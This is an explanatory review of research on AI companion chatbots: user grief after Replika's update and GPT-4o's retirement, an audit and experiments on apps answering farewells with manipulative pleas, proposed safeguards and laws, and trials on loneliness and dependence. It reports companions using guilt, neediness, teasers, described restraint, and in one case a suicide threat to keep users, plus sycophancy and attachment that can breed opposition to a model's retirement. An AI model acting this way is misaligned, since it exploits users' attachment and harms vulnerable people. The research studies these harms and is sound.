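De Freitas and colleagues explain the reaction by "identity discontinuity", the feeling that a company has replaced the companion with a different one. They draw on research showing that when people judge whether someone is still the same person, a change in moral character or personality counts for more than a loss of memories. A Replika could therefore keep its name, face and chat history and still seem like a different companion once it turned cold.

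Two randomized experiments tested this with people who used various companion apps. Participants read about an imaginary update to their own companion and rated how much they would mourn, how much less they would value the app, and how far the companion had lost its identity.

| Experiment | Imagined update | Average mourning score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| First (320 users) | No change | 8.5 |
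| First | No change, but the company offers a return to the original | 16.2 |
| First | The companion turns cold and rejects the user | 50.6 |
| First | The companion turns cold, but the company offers a return to the original | 39.0 |
| Second (302 users) | No change | 13.9 |
| Second | The companion understands language better | 21.4 |
| Second | The companion can talk to thousands more users and is in love with over 600 others | 40.0 |

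The second experiment shows that even an improvement can feel like a loss if it makes the relationship less special. In the first experiment, the option to go back reduced mourning, but people still mourned much more than they did without a change. When nothing had changed, offering the option increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

Random assignment shows that the imagined updates caused the differences in mourning, but it doesn't show that lost identity was the reason. Participants answered all the questions on one page, in random order, and someone upset by the scenario may have rated everything highly. Participants also only imagined the loss, and a real one may feel different.

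In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) suggests that users also recognize a companion by its relationship with them, for example through shared memories and routines. The theory is about robots that people live with for years, and Ru presents it as a conjecture to be tested.

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, closely read about 800 posts from five Reddit forums and found that users often saw their companion as separate from the company's software. After an update, they described it as possessed or "trapped behind the Safety Layer" rather than replaced. Some tried to rebuild it on another service from saved conversations.

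According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, users who thought the change was reversible kept trying to repair the companion, while those who thought it was final tended to look back and move on. One user who kept loading old conversations into a chatbot called this a "cyclical sequence of pain". Users who had chosen to end the relationship seemed to find closure more easily. But the evidence for these patterns is mixed, because the paper's summary table lists repeated repair attempts under every type of ending, including those that users chose.

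### OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the older model. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

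*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence, such as work built around its style. One student, quoted in press coverage, told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who used the hashtag had mostly already taken a side, so the percentages don't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole.

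Wu followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Users objected to the loss of access and to other changes. From September 2025, for example, OpenAI could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user had picked. Users who could still select GPT-4o could therefore lose it during the conversations in which they most wanted it.

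Critics of GPT-4o saw the protest against its retirement as a sign that users' attachment was a safety concern. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Users called the newer models cold and robotic, but the paper concluded that empathy was not what had changed.

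Replika's update seems to have hurt its users more than the withdrawal of GPT-4o hurt ChatGPT users. De Freitas describes a later version of the Replika study that compared Reddit posts about both events. Both provoked a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion was completely gone. On both products, signs of poor mental health were more common among users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. Users' attachment to the chatbot therefore mattered, as well as the company's marketing.

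### When a safety change causes distress

Luka changed Replika after a regulator raised concerns about minors. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a better product, but it also listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among the improvements over GPT-4o (a later section covers GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users). Both changes may have protected some users, but they distressed others.

Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a company altered or withdrew a chatbot that people were using as a companion. In half of them, the company acted for safety or regulatory reasons, a category that also includes copyright claims and app-store rules. In 20 cases the company did not adequately warn users, and in 22 it offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations.

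For 19 of these events, Do and colleagues analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to correct for wider trends. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% after a change, and the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 11%. The 95% interval for the suicidal expression estimate includes no change.

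The kind of change made a larger difference. Relative to the forums' earlier levels, the odds of suicidal expression were about 46% higher after changes that took away a way of relating to the companion, as Replika's did, than after other changes. The odds of loneliness were 49% higher where the company offered no help with the transition.

These figures come from software that classifies language, not from diagnoses. Apart from shutdowns and losses of access, Do and colleagues included only changes that had already drawn complaints, so a typical update is probably less harmful. They also didn't compare safety changes with commercial ones. Their results are a reason to plan safety changes carefully, but they can't show whether a particular change did more harm than good. Users' grief can't show this either, because people grieve for both good and bad relationships.

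Letting users return to the old version eased mourning in the experiment, but it also brings back the old behaviour, which is a problem if that behaviour was dangerous. Luka partly avoided this problem by tightening age checks and restoring the feature only for existing users. These steps addressed the concern about minors better than any concern about adults who had become dependent.

### Designing an ending

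*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists two relevant hazards: relationships with companions have no natural endpoint, and the company can shut the product down. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose to deal with both by building an ending into the companion from the start. Their four design principles ask companies to:

- give users a clear ending, and let them choose it where possible
- make room for grief while directing attention to what comes next
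- treat roleplay as practice for human relationships, with a visible label and an exit button
- steer users towards other people

The researchers' prototype companion is a cloud, chosen because clouds form and disperse. When a user has made progress, for example by contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app suggests ending the relationship with the companion. It then reviews the social skills the user has practised and helps them write to someone they know. For changes the company initiates, the researchers recommend assessing the likely effect on users beforehand, running the old and new models side by side for a while, and letting users export their conversations.

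Poonsiriwong and colleagues say that these designs "have not yet been empirically evaluated". They also acknowledge that some users turn to a companion because they have no accepting community to return to. An app that keeps suggesting these users move on could take away their main source of support.

Companies have tried some of the individual measures. Inflection let users of its Pi chatbot export their conversations when it shifted its focus to business customers. Embodied, which made a companion robot for children called Moxie, released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working after the company closed. Soulmate, another companion app, gave users about a week's notice of its shutdown but no practical help, and they organized digital funerals.

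The most direct test of advance warning is an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2026), which Do and colleagues summarize. People who knew that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end felt less loss than people whose conversation stopped suddenly, and the warning helped the more attached people most. But in Do and colleagues' own data, advance notice made no clear difference to people's immediate reaction.

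Studies also conflict on whether companies should keep the old version available. De Freitas and colleagues found that being able to return to it reduces mourning, while Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that the hope of recovering a companion can keep users trying to repair it. The experiment measured only a first reaction to an imagined update, and the forum posts each captured a single moment, so neither study can show which approach leaves users better off months later.

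## Companion apps that pressure users not to leave

A user who feels attached to a companion chatbot may find it hard to end a conversation, and several popular apps make it harder by answering a goodbye with a plea, a question or a teaser. The main study of these replies is De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which combines an audit of six apps with experiments on how the replies affect people.

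*I exist solely for you, remember?* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that 11% to 20% of users in the researchers' data said goodbye before leaving the app, and that on some apps more than half did so after a long conversation. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and a company that earns money from engagement has a reason to delay them.

### The audit

The researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They began each test with a new account or a fresh conversation, so earlier chats could not influence the reply. After four exchanges they sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the chatbot's reply. They did this 200 times for each app. Two researchers then independently checked every reply for six manipulative tactics, and the team analysed only the replies they agreed on.

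| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | The chatbot offers to show a selfie it took today | 16% |
| Restraint | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm | 13% |
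| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, used none. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. An early Futurism article by Tangermann gave 43% instead of 37.4%.

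Some of these replies, such as "you're leaving already?", are close to what a friendly host might say, and that tactic was the most common one. But even if every reply in that category were harmless, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps would still have used another tactic.

### What the replies did to people

In the first experiment, 1,161 paid participants chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then sent a prepared farewell. Jessie answered at random with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit (the researchers did not test ignoring the goodbye). Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

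In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and whether the company deserved to be sued. The table shows both sets of results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent | Intention to quit (out of 100) | Company deserves to be sued (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 | 17 |
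| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 | 17 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 | 37 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 | 20 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 | 31 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The study's best-known figure, an increase of "up to 14x", refers to the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). The increase looks large because most people in the neutral group left without writing anything more. In absolute terms, the fear-of-missing-out reply added about three messages and 80 seconds.

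Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave, but a company that measures engagement by counting messages would count them as increased engagement. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants wrote again after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these participants said again that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

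### Why people stayed

To test why people stayed, the researchers asked participants how curious, angry or guilty they had felt just after Jessie's reply, and how interested they had been in an enjoyable chat. Curiosity accounted for the effect of the teaser. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not for the extra time. This pattern fits people stopping briefly to object. One wrote, "Sorry that's a little creepy." Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed.

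Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the teaser with a neutral goodbye after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The teaser raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15.

The evidence about why people stayed is weaker than the evidence that the replies kept them chatting, because participants rated their feelings only after the conversation ended. People who reported more curiosity also tended to report more enjoyment, which makes the two hard to separate.

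### Whether the tactic pays

The needy and controlling replies seem to serve a company poorly. Emotional neglect and restraint kept people for less time than the teaser did, and they made readers much more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and blame the company. A company has most reason to keep the teaser, because it held people longest and caused no detectable backlash.

In Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas says people are poor at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own data suggest they partly notice it, since readers rated the teaser as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the company. De Freitas (2026), in the abstract of a talk about the study, adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. Teaching users to recognize the teaser might therefore partly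 protect them.

The results on legal risk are the opinions of ordinary readers, so they are weak evidence of what a court would decide. Readers rated the company's liability at 58 out of 100 even after a neutral goodbye, so many may have been expressing a general view that companies should be held responsible for their chatbots. The figures for quitting also measure only intentions, reported by people who imagined using the app.

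### How such replies could arise without a designer

An audit shows what a chatbot writes, but not whether anyone at the company intended it. A developer may have instructed the model to keep users talking, but there are two other possible explanations that don't involve such an instruction.

Companion apps may plead with users to stay because of training on engagement. If a company rewards its model for replies that lead to longer conversations, and pleas delay some users, the model will learn to plead more often, even if no employee ever reads the pleas. The pleading could also come from imitation. Romantic fiction and online role-play contain many characters who protest when a lover leaves, so a model trained on them is likely to answer a goodbye with a protest. The replies in which the companion restrains the user describe actions between asterisks, a convention of written role-play.

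De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp leave the cause open, but their data fit imitation somewhat better than training on engagement. Training on engagement should favour the replies that keep people chatting longest. In the experiment, those were the replies that used fear of missing out, yet this tactic appeared in only 16% of the manipulative replies in the audit. Premature exit was much less effective but appeared in 34%. This evidence is weak, and the replies that keep paid participants chatting may differ from those that work on regular users.

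Flourish shows that a companion chatbot need not pressure users to stay. The researchers take this as support for their view that a company's aims shape its chatbot's behaviour. But Flourish may differ from the other apps in its model, instructions and training, so the comparison can't identify the cause. A better test would send the same farewells to one model before and after it was trained to increase engagement, keeping its character and instructions the same. Protests that were already common before the training would point to imitation, while a sharp rise afterwards would point to the training. Only someone with access to a company's models could run this test.

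### From strangers to attached users

The researchers wrote the farewells themselves, although the study's abstract calls them "1,200 real farewells". Only the replies came from the apps. A chatbot may respond differently to someone it has talked to for months. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers had to choose among popular characters, so some of the difference between apps may come from the characters, since one written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object to any goodbye.

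The percentages may also be out of date, because the audit took place before 24 May 2025, when the researchers ran their first experiment with replies from it.

Another weakness of the experiments is that participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes at most. In his paper on attachment, De Freitas predicts that pleas will work better on attached users, because by leaving they give up a source of comfort and also seem to abandon someone who needs them. The experiments' finding on guilt is the most likely to change with such users, since people seldom feel guilty about leaving a stranger.

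Two studies of more committed users support this. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some users felt guilty when a companion seemed hurt by their absence or by their offline relationships, even though they knew the companion was artificial. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a companion chatbot when they were 18 to 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship.

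Neither study can show how common such pressure is, because both relied on people who chose to share their experiences. But the interviews show that the pressure can go beyond a single conversation and make it harder to end the relationship.

### Ease of exit

Namvarpour and colleagues propose a remedy called "ease of exit", meaning that users can pause, reset or end the relationship without pressure or loss of control. It is one of four principles in CARE, a framework for chatbot design. The others concern the user's wider needs, awareness of attachment, and empathy that doesn't mislead users about what the chatbot is.

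Under this principle, a chatbot would let conversations end naturally and would not express jealousy, neediness or distress when the user leaves. Users could delete its memories of them or take their chat history elsewhere. They could also pause new contact without erasing anything, and a reset would remove only what they selected.

The researchers would enforce these rules with a "companion harness", software around the language model that checks each reply before the user sees it. It could flag farewells that use guilt, fear of missing out or claims that the chatbot will suffer. Because it checks the text itself, it would work whatever caused the model to write the reply. It would also catch the teaser, which users are less likely to object to.

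Namvarpour and colleagues have not tested the harness, and they list a comparison of pressuring and non-pressuring farewells as future work. Flourish's 200 replies suggest that an app can say goodbye without manipulating users, but it is unknown whether this makes users less dependent.

### Laws in Washington and Oregon

Two American states have passed laws against this kind of pressure, but the laws protect only minors. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

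Washington's HB 2225 requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a companion chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The House version, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), lists eight such techniques, including "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when the user wants to end a conversation, cut back or delete the account. *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, by the law firm Hunton, describes the same ban in the enacted version, which also lets individuals sue.

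Oregon's SB 1546 prohibits a chatbot from sending a message that "simulates emotional distress" to a minor who wants to stop chatting, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). The law applies when a company has reason to believe that the user is a minor. Washington's law applies only when the company knows that the user is a minor or the chatbot is directed at minors, so it may not cover a general-audience chatbot if the company never checks ages.

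Washington's ban on simulated distress clearly covers "I exist solely for you, remember?" The teaser was the most effective tactic in the experiments, but the law addresses it least directly because a teaser expresses no distress. A court would have to find that it falls under the general ban on manipulative techniques or another item on the list, such as statements "designed to discourage taking breaks".

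The wording also affects whether a company's intentions matter. Several items on Washington's list, including the one on excessive praise, cover only output "designed" to have a certain effect. The item on simulated distress has no such condition, so a company would gain little by arguing that its chatbot learned the behavior from role-play text.

Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), testimony from an American think tank, criticized the bill's definitions as vague and called for objective, testable requirements. That criticism is stronger for "excessive praise" than for the rule on goodbyes, which a regulator could check much as the researchers did, by saying goodbye from a test account registered to a minor and reading the reply.

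## Randomized trials of chatbot companionship

The farewell experiments lasted minutes, but researchers have also run three randomized trials, with about 4,700 adults in total, to test whether weeks of conversation with a chatbot make people lonelier or more dependent. On average, people who talked to a warmer or more personal chatbot did not end up measurably lonelier than those in the comparison groups. However, one trial found that warmth increased attachment, and other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a chatbot can relieve loneliness at all.

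### ChatGPT by text and by voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial of 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. OpenAI employed four of the paper's eleven authors. Shi and colleagues drew their figures on the growing preference for confiding in AI from the same trial. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

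The researchers randomly assigned each person a way of using ChatGPT. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some talked to a more engaging one. Within each of these groups, some people could discuss anything, while others received a daily prompt on either a personal or a non-personal topic, making nine combinations in all. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it.

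Neither the mode nor the topic had a statistically significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Every group used ChatGPT, though, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without it. Over the month, participants on average became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that the same changes might have occurred in people who didn't use ChatGPT.

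Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) took this to show that heavy use "doesn't make people feel good". The trial can't support that causal claim, because the researchers assigned modes and topics at random but let participants decide how long to talk.

If a participant's partner moves out in the second week, she may be lonelier by day 28 and also talk to ChatGPT for an hour every night. Cases like hers would make use and loneliness correlate even if the conversations had no effect or helped a little. Adjusting for loneliness on day 1 wouldn't fix this, because the separation came later. In the same article, Fang asks whether loneliness increases use or use increases loneliness. To find out, researchers would have to vary the amount of use at random, and a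 later section covers a trial that did so by having people give up AI. The correlations were also small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06 according to Guingrich and Graziano.

The paper's wording changed during 2025. In May, AI Frontiers reported that voice had reduced loneliness and dependence compared with text at low to moderate use, and that the benefit shrank at high use. The abstract of the later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, no longer mentions a benefit from voice and reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The earlier claim about voice was partly correlational, because the researchers assigned participants to voice or text but let them choose how much to talk.

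### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used a steering vector to vary how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend people. A steering vector changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and recalculates them in a series of layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's own numbers at one layer. If the model's numbers at that layer are h and the steering vector is v, the model continues with h + λv instead of h, where the multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength of the steering.

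To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues used almost 16,000 examples, each pairing two replies to the same message. One reply sought a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, expressing feelings or taking a personal interest, and the other was impersonal. Software then adjusted the vector until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the impersonal ones more likely.

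The trial ran Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with the multiplier set to −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. The model is cold and formal at −1, behaves as usual at 0, and is warmest at +1.

Written instructions such as "be friendly" would have been simpler than steering, but users can get a model to drop them. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its manner partway through a conversation. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, models with written instructions shifted by about four points and steered models by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered model also changed its manner when asked, so the main analysis leaves out that setting (0) and compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

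The model's sycophancy score also rose with its warmth setting, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though participants encountered a narrower range of settings. Some of the effects that Kirk and colleagues attribute to warmth may therefore be due to sycophancy.

### What a month of warmth did

The main trial included 2,028 UK adults, the same people whose survey answers on AI companionship appear earlier in this reference. Each weekday for four weeks, participants talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, with a model that either remembered earlier chats or didn't. About 1,800 people finished the trial.

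In a parallel study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. People were randomly assigned to settings within each study but not to one study or the other, so comparisons between daily and single use are weaker evidence than comparisons between warm and cold models.

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session and those of the cold models rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from participants finding the cold models more engaging over time. Participants found the warm and cold models equally helpful throughout.

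To measure separation distress, a sign of attachment, Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was 6 points higher with the warm models. People who had used the warm models also rated feeling understood about 10 points higher and their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher. Among those who had only one session, warmth had no detectable effect on that likelihood a month later.

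Engagement and attachment both peaked at the moderate setting of +0.5. Some people disliked the warmest setting, perhaps because a machine that claims lived experience and strong emotions seems uncanny. The median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at about +0.28. The closest of the trial's five settings is +0.5, which had the greatest effect.

To check whether attachment showed in behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would be shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and leaving at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, yet 44% did it. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. Overall, warm models did not produce significantly more goodbyes than cold ones. These results are stronger evidence that repeated use builds attachment than that warmth does.

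The models' warmth had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and wellbeing) and another for social health (loneliness and contact with others). The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations (SD) for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). The SD is a measure of how much people's scores vary. Any average effect of warmth over a month of short conversations was therefore probably very small.

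People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who debated policy. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the policy debates helped people rather than that the emotional talks harmed them, because people who had emotional talks ended up about as well as people who had only one session. But this explanation relies on comparing two studies, and participants were not randomly assigned between them.

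### Wanting more while liking less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two normally rise and fall together, but in addiction a person can crave something they no longer enjoy much.

Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in each participant. They measured liking by the ratings after each conversation and wanting by the weekly question about sadness, then checked whether each rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency formation.

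This pattern was more common with the warm models (odds ratio 1.28). Kirk and colleagues converted the odds ratio into a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that for every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one more would show the pattern.

To illustrate the conversion, suppose 21% of people with a cold model show the pattern, which would fit the overall figure of 23%.

- The odds with a cold model are 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.27.
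- Multiplying by 1.28 gives the odds with a warm model, about 0.34.
- Odds of 0.34 correspond to a share of 0.34 ÷ 1.34, or about 25%.
- The unrounded difference is about 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

In this example, 25 of every 100 people with a warm model show the pattern, but 21 of the 100 would have shown it even with a cold one. The combined effect of warmth and topic was larger. Comparing warm models and emotional topics with cold models and policy debates gave an odds ratio of 1.70 and a number needed to harm of 11.

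The pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, although the measure has "harm" in its name. A diagnosis of dependence would require evidence that use had damaged the person's life, which nobody assessed. Kirk and colleagues sorted people by the direction of change, whatever its size, so someone whose liking fell by one point while their sadness rose by one point would fit the pattern. They also ran checks that took the size of the changes into account.

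Another weakness of the measure of wanting is that sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access for good and the question probably meant something different to them. The end of the trial may therefore have inflated the 23%, but it is less likely to explain the difference between warm and cold models, because both groups were about to lose access.

### Replika against word games

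Guingrich and Graziano, at Princeton University, randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing New York Times word games such as Wordle and Connections. The games make a good comparison because they also involve typing words into an app alone every day. Participants sent screenshots to prove they had done the task.

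The analysis covers the 155 people who finished. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or how participants thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a greater desire for connection than the games group, by almost half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference was gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a desire to connect with other people, but the questions asked only whether participants wanted support, company or someone to talk to "right now", which Replika might have provided.

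In the Replika group, participants who began with a stronger desire for connection were more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their relationships, usually a good one. These are correlations based on participants' own judgments. On the separate questionnaire about social health, people who saw Replika as humanlike did no better or worse than the rest.

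Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey about whether they had carried on.

| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Continued after the trial | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still using it at the follow-up | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

The word games were clearly more habit-forming. This is good evidence that companion chatbots don't become a habit for most people who try them, but weaker evidence about people who seek one out. Guingrich and Graziano had also asked the Replika group not to share sensitive or identifying information, which probably limited how close the conversations could become. A habit is also different from dependence, since someone who plays Wordle every morning can usually miss a day without distress.

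Guingrich and Graziano summarize a smaller experiment in which Chandra and colleagues (2025) encouraged 89 people to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversation for five weeks, while 60 others kept to their usual habits. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

### Experiments that found a benefit

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness. In its experiments, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than talking to an assistant built for tasks, watching YouTube, writing a journal or doing nothing. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

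De Freitas describes this relief as short-lived, since it recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next. A person could feel less lonely after each evening's conversation and be just as lonely as before by the following afternoon.

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) looked for a more lasting effect in 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student exchanged daily texts with a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a journal entry, which was a single sentence according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and Sam worked no better than the journal.

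De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. The meeting may well have helped, but memory is a less likely explanation because access to earlier chats mostly had no effect in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A fellow student can also become a friend and introduce you to others, which makes the comparison less even but is an advantage of talking to people.

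A trial of the wellness app Flourish found more lasting gains. Flourish's chatbot, Sunnie, asks how users are feeling, talks with them briefly and suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or taking a walk. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to six weeks of access to the app or to a waiting list. Both groups became less lonely over the semester, but the students with the app improved slightly faster. They also reported more positive emotion (0.33 SD higher in the sixth week) and a stronger sense of belonging. The app made no significant difference to depression, anxiety or stress.

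The evidence for these gains is fragile. Eight of the eleven wellbeing results that Cachia and colleagues list are significant, with p-values between .013 and .040. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the app had no effect.) Testing eleven outcomes makes a false positive more likely, and none of the eight would remain significant after a standard correction for this. Students on a waiting list also know they are not getting the app, so some of the difference may come from expectation. Because Sunnie sent students to talk to other people, the trial can't show that talking to Sunnie itself helped.

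Three of the researchers also had a stake in the outcome. Cachia and Zhao work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board, and De Freitas advises the company and owns shares in it. De Freitas also co-wrote the audit in which Flourish was the only app that never pressured users to stay.

### A year of ordinary use

No randomized trial covered here lasted longer than six weeks. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year without telling them how to use chatbots. The participants lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and answered four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

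In repeated surveys, when people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to be lonelier later, and when they became lonelier, they tended to use chatbots more afterward. But chatbot use predicted later loneliness only on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected tended to use chatbots more later, while chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

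Chatbot use can come before isolation without causing it. For example, someone who moves to a new city might start using a chatbot in the spring and feel isolated by the summer because of the move. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small in both directions, and cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives could explain it. Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory.

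### Why the results differ

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from what each experiment used as its comparison and when it measured loneliness.

| Study | Participants and duration | Compared with | Effect on loneliness or social health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996 UK adults who began, 4 weeks | A colder version of the same model | No significant difference |
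| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 adults who finished, 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Li and colleagues | 296 students, 2 weeks | A fellow student, or a journal | Worse than the student, no better than the journal |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students, 6 weeks | A waiting list | Slightly less loneliness |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Single sessions and a week of daily use | A person, other activities or nothing | Short-term relief |

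The last study in the table measured how lonely people felt around the time of a conversation, while most of the others asked about loneliness over a longer period. A chatbot can easily reduce loneliness around the time of a conversation without changing it over the longer period. Similarly, in a single trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models left people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month and emotional health stayed the same.

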